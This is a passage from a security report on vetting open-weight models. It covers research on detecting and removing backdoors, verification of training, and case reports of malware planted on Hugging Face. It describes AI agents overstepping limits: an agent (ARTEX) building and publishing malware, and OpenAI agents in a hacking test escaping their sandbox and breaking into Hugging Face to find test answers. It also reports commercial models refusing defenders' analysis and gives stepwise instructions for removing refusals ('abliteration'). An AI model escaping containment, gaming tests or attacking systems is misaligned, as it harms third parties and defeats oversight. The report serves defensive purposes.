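Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add 27 and 58, the user picks a random number, say 41, and asks the program for 27 + 41, which is 68, and 58 − 41, which is 17. The user then asks for 68 + 17, which is 85. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is very likely to be correct even if the program always gets 27 + 58 wrong.

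The same idea works for a model if the correct answers follow a simple pattern. If they are close to a linear function of the input, for example, the user can query the model at random points on a line through the real input and work out the answer from the model's outputs there. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs will probably not affect the random points.

This method needs only a modest number of queries and no access to the weights, but it magnifies ordinary errors. In the basic version for linear functions, the guaranteed limit on the final answer's error is the model's error multiplied by 20 times the number of input values. With 100 input values, the model would have to be within 5 cents on most inputs to guarantee an answer within $100. A second version magnifies errors less, but it assumes that the noise in the real data is harmless.

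The researchers also have methods for polynomials and for some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. They prove that no such method can help with every task. If the correct answers have no pattern, querying the suspect model is no better than learning from new examples. Nobody has shown that summarising an insurance claim has a pattern simple enough for these methods.

The 2022 paper proposed the simpler remedy of averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. This works only if the alterations are larger than the attacker's. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the answers for every input near a chosen one.

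### Checking each input as it arrives

A deployer could also try to recognise a trigger when somebody uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game. The attacker starts with a clean model and receives a randomly chosen trigger, then changes the model's answer to that trigger and to very few other inputs. The defender sees a model and one input, and must decide whether the pair is clean or consists of the backdoored model and its trigger.

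If an efficient algorithm can learn the type of function the model computes, the defender can efficiently detect inputs that trigger the backdoor. The defender trains substitute models on small random samples of the suspect model's own answers. These samples will probably miss the backdoor, so the defender rejects any input on which most substitutes disagree with the suspect model.

Defending a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, takes much less computation. A change that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of a long series of questions. Only about one random input in a trillion reaches any given point 40 questions deep, so the defender can reject inputs that go unusually deep.

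For programs in general, the defender loses if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that the game is fair only because the trigger is random, since an attacker who could choose the trigger could hide a backdoor too easily.

A repository can't complete this check before it releases a model, because the check applies to each input that users later send. For a large language model, training substitutes would also cost far more than most deployers could afford, and a deployer who trained them would have no reason to download the model.

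### Checking the training instead

The remaining option is to check how the publisher made the model. Researchers have looked for ways to do this without relying on the publisher's provenance record.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that repeating the whole training run would take as much computing as the original. Rounding would also normally prevent an exact match. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues solved the rounding problem for a language model with 1.6 billion weights in *OPEN-1B* (2026). Their software adds numbers in the same order on every type of processor, though this makes it slower. Anyone with a suitable home computer can repeat a single training step and get exactly the published result, and many volunteers can divide the steps among themselves.

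In an earlier method, from *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer records which way certain numbers were rounded so that an auditor can round them the same way. If their results differ, they repeatedly halve the range of training steps until they find where the disagreement began. This takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. The researchers used the method to train an image model with 23 million weights and to fine-tune a language model with 117 million.

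Checking only some of the steps takes less work but is less reliable. If a publisher tampered with ten of 100,000 steps, auditors who repeated 1,000 at random would have about a 10 per cent chance of repeating an altered one. Donaghy and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier schemes that give only probabilistic assurance, because a few poisoned examples can be enough to create a backdoor.

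One such scheme, introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), relies on copies of the model that the trainer saves during training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed how to fake this evidence with little computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) presents checks that address the attacks published by then, but the trainer has to give the auditor the training data, code and saved copies, which many commercial publishers would refuse to do.

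Cryptographic proofs can keep the data and weights secret. They also shift most of the computation to the publisher, since a repository can check a proof in seconds or less. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks on one processor.

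*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished large language model performs on text chosen by an auditor, because proving its full training would be impractical. For a model with 13 billion weights, the measured operations took 131 seconds to prove, regardless of how long training had lasted. But this is again a test of the finished model, and the auditor is very unlikely to choose text that contains the trigger.

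Even a perfect proof of training can't rule out a backdoor, because if the declared dataset contains poisoned examples, an honest run will reproduce the backdoor exactly. The proof also has to cover the random numbers, because the attacker in the second 2022 result tampers only with those. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply these numbers or several independent servers could generate them together. OPEN-1B's software computes each random number from a published seed and a position, so a publisher could try many seeds but couldn't choose the numbers individually.

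| Method | What the repository needs | Who bears the main cost | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal without detection | Ability to query the model | Deployer, through extra queries for each answer | Backdoors in tasks without a suitable pattern, probably including most language tasks |
| Checking each input | The model's files | Deployer, who may have to train substitutes | Triggers that the attacker chose; scrambled models |
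| Repeating all the training | Data, code and seeds | Repository, which pays as much as the original trainer | Poison in the declared data |
| Repeating some steps | Data, code, seeds and intermediate copies | Repository, in proportion to the steps repeated | Altered steps that nobody repeats; poison in the declared data |
| Cryptographic proof of training | A proof from the publisher | Publisher, at about 1,000 times the cost of fine-tuning | Poison in the declared data; rigged random numbers, if the proof doesn't cover them |

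For now, fine-tuning is the part of training that a repository can most easily afford to check. If the insurance team wanted a version of a well-known model adapted to claims, the repository could get the training examples from the publisher, inspect them and do the fine-tuning itself. It would then know how that version was made, but it would still have to trust the developer of the base model.

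## Case reports of impersonation and of attacks on repositories

In 2026 security companies reported three campaigns in which attackers published malware on Hugging Face under the names of well-known models. In each campaign, the attackers put ordinary malicious code in a model's folder and relied on people to run it, so they didn't need an undetectable backdoor. Reports on single incidents like these show which checks an attack encountered and where it got past them.

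### A copy of an OpenAI model

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers gained people's trust by copying OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the folder and run a script.

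The script began with decoy code that imitated a model in training. It then fetched a command from an outside website and secretly ran it. The name of the function that did this suggested that it verified checksums, so a programmer who skimmed the script could have mistaken it for a safety check. On Windows computers, the command led to a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and Mac computers, the command failed silently.

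A scanner would have found little in the folder, because the program that stole passwords was never there. The attackers could also change the command on the outside website without touching any file on Hugging Face, so a pinned copy of the folder would have kept the same hash even if the script did something different each time it ran.

A runtime scanner would also have had difficulty detecting the attack. ModelShield would probably not have run a separate script, and it can't observe Windows programs. The program also checked whether it was running in a virtual machine or under a debugger, which an analyst might use to observe it.

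The imitation reached first place on the trending list in under 18 hours, with 667 likes and about 244,000 downloads. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits.

Some of those accounts also followed another publisher, and HiddenLayer found nearly the same script in six more repositories under that publisher's name. The publisher had uploaded them on 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer found the imitation of Privacy Filter. Hugging Face removed the imitation after HiddenLayer reported it.

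A vetted repository that accepted models only from a list of known publisher accounts would have excluded this copy. A signature check would also have exposed it if the real publisher signs its models.

### Fake Qwen2 models

In another campaign, which began in September 2026, the attackers wanted computing power. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven Hugging Face accounts. The attackers disguised the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They hoped to reach people who run models on servers with graphics processors. Someone setting up such a server may load a tiny model to test whether the setup works, and may check it less carefully than the model they plan to use.

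If the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the malicious code ran before any weights loaded. The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a normal Linux process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and deleted any other miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server.

Hugging Face's automatic checks did not detect the harmful instructions, which were in Python files, a type Hugging Face allows in a model's folder. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats. To detect the instructions, a scanner would have had to analyze what the code did.

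Pluto Security found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the linked accounts, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's report came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main model, but a copy from a different account was still available.

Pluto Security also saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had stepped in. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Deleting the miner might not have cleaned an infected server, because the attacker could have left a way back in.

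One of the real-world attacks that ModelShield caught in the spring was also a fake Qwen2 model. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, halaali198 reports that every scanner on the model's page showed either "No issue" or "Queued" (still waiting to run).

### An AI agent that published malware

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published what it called a tuned version of Llama 3.2, a model from Meta. The files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the computer that had made it and posted that computer's secrets on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog found them. The secrets showed that the publisher was ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified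 the person directing it.

The agent had tried three ways to get its code to run: Python files beside the model, malicious pickles, and a chat template. Recent versions of PyTorch block the pickles by default. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, blocks the template attack, but some inference servers don't.

Over the next five hours, the agent uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a loading program would respond. It then renamed the account and published a second fake, named after a model from the French company Mistral. This one had no weight files for a pickle scanner to inspect, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. An attacker who can upload again within hours can use the site's published scan results as feedback.

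The program sent stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face instead of the attacker's own server. A company whose model servers could reach no outside site except Hugging Face would still have lost its passwords. ThreatRoundup advises companies to let these servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

*js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious package on npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages. The package's operator stored malware on Hugging Face and later began putting stolen data in private datasets there.

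| Campaign | Time online | What the hub's scanners showed | Downloads | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | Top of the trending list within 18 hours; gone by 8 May | Not reported | About 244,000, probably inflated | No count |
| Fake Qwen2 models | Two waves between September and late October | No threat found | More than 32,000, including 28,412 for one model | Nine machines seen mining |
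| Fakes published by ARTEX | Less than a day | No warning for the second model | Not reported | None except the agent itself |

Here too, downloads don't show how many computers were infected, as Pluto Security warns of its own figures.

Simple rules would have stopped most of these attacks. The attackers mainly used scripts and Python files that came with the supposed model. A repository that admitted only safetensors weights, and ran them with code from an established library, would have refused those files. Rejecting any "model" without weights would also have caught the most popular Qwen2 fake and the second ARTEX fake.

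### A compromised software package

An attacker who takes over a genuine package can reach its existing users without having to attract them as an impostor would. In May 2026 attackers compromised npm packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for building web applications. TanStack's packages aren't AI software, but the attack reached OpenAI. According to Tech Jack Solutions, OpenAI acknowledged access to a "limited subset of source code" but did not specify which parts.

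AIFlow (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Mac users until 12 June to update all of the company's applications, and that its response stressed the certificates used to sign software. People who had never heard of TanStack had to replace a program because of it.

Checks for impersonation are much less useful here because the package name and the project behind it are both genuine. Pinning helps more because it would have kept the altered version out until a team chose to update. A vetted repository could also wait a few days before admitting a new version, to give other users time to notice problems. That delay would also hold back urgent fixes, so the repository would need a faster route for them.

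### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Attackers can also target the repository itself. Hugging Face runs software that reads uploaded datasets, partly to show users the first few rows. In July 2026 an intruder uploaded malicious datasets that exploited flaws in this software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder ran code on a machine that processes datasets, gained wider privileges, collected passwords for other systems, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

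The intruder turned out to be a group of AI agents running on OpenAI models. They were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, had left the test environment through flaws in JFrog's Artifactory, a package proxy, and apparently went to Hugging Face to find the answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of these actions failed.

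On 16 July Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and it was still checking whether customers were affected. According to the later timeline, the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with the test. They also read some operational records of search queries.

OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster. They had also found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that those accounts could write to the site.

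Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls such findings "bounded", because the intruder may have had the access to publish an unauthorised package even if none was published.

The agents had little reason to alter anyone's model. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud systems was a simulated run. Another intruder might have used similar access to try to plant a backdoored model.

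A deployer could check part of this finding independently. If the insurance team had recorded its model's hashes before 9 July, it could download the same files again and compare the hashes. A publisher's signature would also work if the publisher kept the signing key somewhere else.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened controls on its clusters, and serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It advised users to replace their access tokens in case the agents had obtained them.

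Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety rules blocked many of the requests. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to have a capable model vetted and ready before they need one.

### Flaws in the package proxy

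JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the company about several previously unknown flaws in the version of Artifactory that customers run on their own servers. JFrog released a fix, applied it for its cloud customers, and told the others to upgrade.

Accounts differ on how many flaws the agents used to get out. In July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had exploited one previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and that OpenAI's review had found others. JFrog described a chain of several flaws, and it-daily's *JFrog Confirms Zero Day Attack Involving OpenAI Models* pointed out the mismatch.

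OpenAI's later technical report partly explains why counts of the flaws differ. OpenAI's agents had used one flaw in May to get internet access, another in June to make themselves administrators of the proxy, and a third in July before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The count therefore depends on which weeks it covers.

Counts of the flaws that OpenAI's models discovered are higher. Willison (2026) found eight credited to OpenAI in JFrog's release notes, while Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* gives nine. Neither count shows how many flaws the agents needed to escape.

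JFrog lists 43 security advisories for Artifactory published between 27 July and 28 August 2026, including 13 on the first day. It lists eight from 2024 and none from 2025. The increase is probably due to people and AI models searching harder for flaws, rather than a sudden decline in the software.

The most worrying flaws for a repository's users are those that could change what they download. One of the 43 could let someone without an account place untrusted package content in Artifactory's cache. Another could let an ordinary user corrupt the cached descriptions of packages, which might cause the proxy to fetch untrusted content. Checking files against hashes from the original publishers would reveal alterations, but hashes computed from the proxy's own copies after an attack would match the altered files.

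The most recent of the 43, published on 28 August, could let anyone able to reach a server with default settings become its administrator. Attackers began exploiting it within days, according to SecurityWeek. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws under attack on 2 September. JFrog had already protected its cloud customers, so the danger was to organisations running their own servers that had not yet upgraded.

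### Opening files in order to check them

Malware scanners face the same danger as the other software that the agents attacked at Hugging Face, because they also have to read files from strangers. An attacker can exploit a mistake in how a static scanner interprets a file's structure. A runtime scanner runs a stranger's code on purpose. A repository that adds checks for more formats therefore also adds software that someone can attack.

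In June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in the Transformers library that let a model's configuration file run an attacker's code when the model was loaded normally. The flaw worked even with `trust_remote_code` turned off, the setting organisations use to inspect unfamiliar models safely, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). A repository that loaded a malicious model to vet it could have run the attacker's code on its own systems.

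A repository should assume that some file will eventually take over the computer that opens it, and keep nothing valuable on that computer. It can open each upload on a temporary machine that holds no passwords and can't reach other internal systems, record a short result, and delete the machine. At Hugging Face, the software that read datasets had access to secrets and tokens for other systems, which helped the agents get further. ARTEX made a similar mistake when it tested its malware on a computer that held ARTEX's own keys.

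Isolating the test machine makes some attacks harder to observe. Without an internet connection, a script like the one in the fake Privacy Filter can't fetch its command, so the theft doesn't happen during the test. The scanner can still record the attempt to connect, and a repository could reasonably reject a model for that alone.

### One store for many users

A central store also concentrates risk. If 1,000 companies each run their own store, and each store has a 1 per cent chance of a serious intrusion every year, about ten companies a year will suffer one. If all 1,000 share one store with the same 1 per cent chance, the long-run average is still ten a year, but in most years no company is affected, and about once a century all 1,000 are exposed together.

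The central store probably has better security staff than most of its users could afford, but attackers also have more to gain from breaking into it. At Hugging Face, which serves millions of models, the agents got into its internal systems through a few malicious datasets.

The main reply to this objection is that a central store can fix a flaw or withdraw an artifact once for everyone. JFrog's cloud customers were protected without doing anything, while organisations running their own Artifactory servers had to upgrade them. Hugging Face disabled all 13 ARTEX repositories within a day. With 1,000 separate stores, 1,000 administrators would have had to learn of the problem and act on it, and some would have been slow.

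This is a strong argument for central repair, but recall is less complete. KIberblick found one of the Malspark models on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled it. A vetted repository can recall a model more completely if it requires users to log in and records which version each one downloads, because it can then tell the users who downloaded an affected version to delete it.

An organisation can also keep its own copies of approved files so that it can continue working while the central store is offline, but it then has to follow the store's recall notices itself.

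### What gets reported

All three impersonation campaigns were easy to notice. The fake Privacy Filter was at the top of a public list, the Qwen2 attacker left backup files behind, and ARTEX published its own secrets. An attacker who copied a less famous model and avoided such mistakes would be much less likely to appear in a report.

People also rarely report attacks that the checks stop. If a company's vetted repository refused the fake Qwen2 models, its staff had little reason to write about it. The reported cases therefore can't show what share of attacks the checks stop, and they probably make the checks look less effective than they are.

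Many of the organisations that publish these reports have something to sell or a reputation to protect. HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems. JFrog sells a package proxy and supplies one of the scanners that missed the malicious code in the Qwen2 campaign. Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated their own failures, although both brought in outside specialists. These interests are more likely to affect which incidents the organisations publicise and what lessons they draw than the accuracy of their technical findings, some of which other researchers can check by examining the malicious files.

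JFrog argues that the speed of repair is now the most important factor in security. It reports that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but doesn't identify that event. OpenAI says that its agents took over an Artifactory server on 26 June and that it reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. The two-day figure may be accurate for a later event, but it doesn't cover the whole episode.

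Early accounts can also be wrong. Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, first appeared to be another victim of the OpenAI models. Hugging Face later revised its timeline to clarify that nobody had broken into Modal's systems, and that the agents had used an unsecured program belonging to one of Modal's customers.

Hugging Face could fill some of these gaps by publishing how many malicious uploads it blocks, how many it finds only later, and how long those stay online. Outsiders could then estimate how often its checks fail.

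## What a vetted source changes for those who deploy AI

When a hub removes a model, programs that already use it may keep their copies. To find out how far unsafe models spread, Nguyen, Le and Babar (*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, 2026) searched for the 16,977 models that Protect AI's public database listed as unsafe in January 2026. They looked in code on GitHub, in projects that publish software packages, in the records of fine-tuned models, and in Spaces, the applications that Hugging Face hosts.

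| Place searched | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly containers |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models with 22,963 downloads |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One model that classifies text as positive or negative had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 GitHub projects and 82 Spaces, and others had fine-tuned it into 24 more models.

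These figures measure exposure, not infections. A flagged file may contain nothing malicious, and the model with the most mentions was a tiny one that Hugging Face made to test its own software. Some programs that name a model may never load it. The figures may also miss some exposure, because the search couldn't cover private code or model names that a program assembles as it runs.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked at how programs load the models. They turned 1,156 Python files into graphs of how data moves through the code, then searched for the most common patterns around a flagged model's name. None of the patterns included a hash check or any other test of the model's identity. The search kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each framework, so it could have missed a few projects that do run such checks.

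They found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model through a function that might trigger the reported flaw, and judged 553 of them exposed. In 261 of these, the programmer had omitted or turned off an available protection against malicious pickles. That number probably overstates the danger, because recent versions of PyTorch apply the protection by default. But 48 programs explicitly set `trust_remote_code` to true, which is harder to excuse.

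### Withdrawing a model that others have built on

If a program downloads a model each time it runs, it will fail once the model is deleted, and its owner will notice. People who have saved copies, or containers that include the weights, need a warning, but the operators of a public hub may not know who they are.

Whether a fine-tuned model inherits a flaw depends on the kind of flaw. Fine-tuning software normally writes the new model to a new file, which leaves behind any code that an attacker added to the old one. But the new file keeps most of what the original model learned, so it may keep a backdoor. A repository recalling a model therefore mainly has to find copies if the problem is malicious code, but if it is a backdoor, the repository also has to find the models derived from it, including any that people have since converted to safetensors.

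Hugging Face lets publishers name the model they started from, and Nguyen and colleagues used these labels to find the 419 derived models. Publishers can leave the label out, so the true number is probably higher. A vetted repository could refuse any fine-tuned model whose publisher doesn't name the original model, and could compare the two models' weights to check the claim.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a public, machine-readable list of model flaws, so that a warning about one model would also reach users of models derived from it. Python and JavaScript programmers already have tools that warn them when a project depends on a package with a known flaw. The researchers describe the equivalent tools for models as missing or immature.

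Their study shows that programmers seldom add the checks themselves. It can't show how many of these exposures a vetted repository would have prevented, because it has no comparison group of organisations that used one.

### How people choose and check models

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 95 programmers who had used Hugging Face models in GitHub projects, and 50 people who publish models. When asked for the three biggest risks of reusing a model, 42.1 per cent of the programmers chose performance that falls short of the publisher's claims, and only 18.9 per cent chose security flaws in the weights or code.

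To verify the model they were building on, 40 per cent of users relied on the hub's labels and descriptions, 34.7 per cent on academic papers and 24.2 per cent on the reputation of the organisation behind it. Only 14.7 per cent inspected the weights or audited the model by hand, and 11.6 per cent did not verify the model at all. The descriptions are a weak basis for trust, since only 22 per cent of publishers said they fully document more than four-fifths of their models.

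The researchers also asked what people do when they learn that a parent model has a flaw. Both groups mostly test their own model's behavior and rely less on tracing which models descend from the faulty one. Tracing would work better for a backdoor, because a record of ancestry identifies every affected model even if nobody knows the trigger.

About one in 20 invited users took part, and all had public projects on GitHub. A large insurer with its own security department may well be more careful than they were.

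### What a shared store makes easier

If 30 teams in a company want the same model, a vetted repository can check it once and give them all the same copy. This saves work and, more importantly, means the check gets done. Hugging Face advises users to choose trusted sources, read any code and pin an exact version, but doesn't require these steps. Its library for downloading datasets doesn't compare the files with recorded hashes unless the user asks. A company's own store can pin every version and compare every hash by default.

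The store is also a convenient place to enforce rules. Nguyen and colleagues found that programs written for many frameworks download models through the same few functions. A company can direct those functions to its own store and block the public hub. A ban on pickle files or custom code then applies to every project that uses those functions, and programmers don't have to remember a setting.

When a store requires a login, its download log also serves as an inventory that no one has to compile by hand. People resist that work. None of the publishers in Ajibode and colleagues' survey chose tools that generate a bill of materials for AI as a likely improvement, and one compared tracking every data source to counting grains of sand. The log covers only what leaves the store, so if the insurance team fine-tunes a model and passes it to another department, the team has to register the new version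 to keep the inventory complete.

Suppose the repository learns that the insurance team's model has a backdoor. It can then do the following:

1. It blocks new downloads of that version and of every registered descendant.
2. It uses the log to find each team that has a copy.
3. It tells those teams to stop the model, rebuild any containers that include it and delete saved copies.
4. It offers an earlier version or another approved model as a replacement.
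5. It keeps one isolated copy so that investigators can study the backdoor.

The teams would also have to review decisions the model had already made. Deleting the weights doesn't reverse a fraudulent payment.

### What the store costs

If a repository receives 40 requests a month and spends six hours reviewing each, it needs one and a half full-time reviewers before it rechecks anything it has already admitted. Digregorio and colleagues point out that lists of permitted functions also need continual upkeep, because harmless models start to use functions the lists don't include.

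While a new version waits for review, users go without any fixes it contains. A faster route for urgent fixes works only if someone has the authority to decide which fixes are urgent.

A small catalogue can also be expensive. In *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, Dille (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argues that open-weight models lower the cost of AI across many industries. Some of that saving comes from choosing a model that fits the job. If the store has approved only three large models, the insurance team may pay to run one of them when a small model would have been enough. Users in Ajibode and colleagues' survey often switched models when one was badly documented, which is harder with only three to choose from.

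Slow reviews and a limited selection encourage people to go around the store. If the store's checks catch 93 per cent of malicious models but only 80 per cent of downloads go through it, the company catches about 74 per cent of the malicious models people download, assuming both routes carry the same share. The real figure would probably be lower, because people tend to go elsewhere for unusual models that the store doesn't have. Blocking the public hub on company networks helps, but answering requests quickly and politely may help as much.

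### Screening 10,000 models

Suppose a repository screens 10,000 candidate models, of which 4 are malicious, close to the rate Ali and Case found on Hugging Face. Its scanner catches 93 per cent of the malicious models, as ModelAudit did in one of their tests, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The 1 per cent is an assumption and is probably too low, because ModelAudit wrongly flagged far more than that in another test.

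On average, the scanner catches 4 × 0.93 = 3.72 malicious models and flags 9,996 × 0.01 ≈ 100 harmless ones. Of the roughly 104 models it flags, about one in 28 is malicious. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it would flag about 504 models, and about one in 135 would be malicious.

At half an hour each, the 104 reviews take 52 hours. If someone reviews them in random order, there is about a 45 per cent chance that the first 20 are all false alarms. After ten hours of false alarms, a reviewer could easily start to assume that every alarm is false. If tired reviewers wrongly clear one in ten of the malicious models they review, the overall detection rate drops from 93 to about 84 per cent.

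A model that passes has about a one in 35,000 chance of being malicious, compared with one in 2,500 before scanning. But there is still about a 25 per cent chance that at least one of the four malicious models has passed. The repository could honestly call every passing model "scanned", but it couldn't promise that none was malicious.

Adding another scanner with the same two error rates would help a repository less if the scanners miss the same models. In the table, their false alarms are assumed to be independent.

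| Arrangement | Malicious models caught, of 4 | Malicious models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner | 3.72 | 0.28 | 100 |
| Two scanners with independent misses; review if either flags | 3.98 | 0.02 | 199 |
| Two scanners with the same blind spot; review if either flags | 3.72 | 0.28 | 199 |
| Two scanners with independent misses; review only if both flag | 3.46 | 0.54 | 1 |

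A second scanner doubles the reviewers' work but catches nothing extra if it misses the same files as the first. This can easily happen when scanners rely on similar lists or support the same formats. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two malicious models to Hugging Face in the Skops format, which none of the site's scanners supported. PickleScan reported "not a pickle", JFrog reported "not a model", and ClamAV and Protect AI found no issue. Hugging Face combined these results into the label "Safe".

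Such labels affect how people behave. In the same researchers' survey, 39 of 53 people (73.6 per cent) said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files. A repository could make its label more informative by listing which scanners could read the file. Adding a different kind of check, such as a runtime scan or a ban on formats that permit code, would also help more than adding another scanner that reads the files in the same way.

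### When the file is safe but the model isn't

A model can pass every file check and still help with almost any request. Many open-weight models are trained to refuse some requests, such as help with writing ransomware. People have learned to remove these refusals, which is called "abliteration". Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or similar in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

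The technique grew out of a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused. A common version works like this:

1. Someone runs the model on harmful requests, which it refuses, and on harmless ones, which it answers.
2. They average the model's internal activity over each group and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *r* associated with refusing.
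3. They replace each matrix of weights *W* that adds to this activity with *W* − *r r*ᵀ*W*. The matrix can then no longer push the activity in that direction.

The new file has the same format and number of weights as the original and contains no malicious code, so a malware scanner would find nothing. Its hash differs from the original's, so comparing the two hashes would expose someone who passed the new model off as the original. But most publishers of these models advertise what they have done, and they can sign the result as their own.

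Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". Other models by the same publisher stayed up, including another abliterated GLM-5.3, and Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face did not explain the difference. In tests that Anthropic reported in September, the unmodified GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In a separate set of tests, GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed complied with every harmful request.

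Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the result is just "an answering machine" and that people won't necessarily misuse it. That is a reasonable point about many users. Security staff, for example, sometimes need a model that will discuss attacks, as Hugging Face's staff found in July when commercial models refused to help them. But the insurance team needs to know what the model will do. Missing refusals might matter little in a program that only summarises claims for staff, but they would matter a great deal in a chatbot that answers the public.

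Missing refusals are much easier to detect than a backdoor, because no secret trigger hides them. The publisher of the surviving GLM-5.3 version says it refuses 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. A repository that sent it 200 such requests would expect about 15 refusals, and could run the same test on the original for comparison. The repository could then put the results on the model's label or restrict the model to staff who need it.

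### US government testing

The US government's programme for testing advanced models before release does not appear to cover open-weight models. President Trump ordered the voluntary programme in June 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the version officials showed companies on 4 August included a 30-day government review before release. That version applied only to closed-source models.

Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies at the time that they might add open-weight models later. By 13 August the White House was reportedly preparing to do so (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back*, 2026). It is hard to tell what happened next, because officials finalised the rules in August without publishing them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions*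 (2026) still listed the models covered among the things outsiders didn't know. As of early December, no one had publicly confirmed that the programme had expanded.

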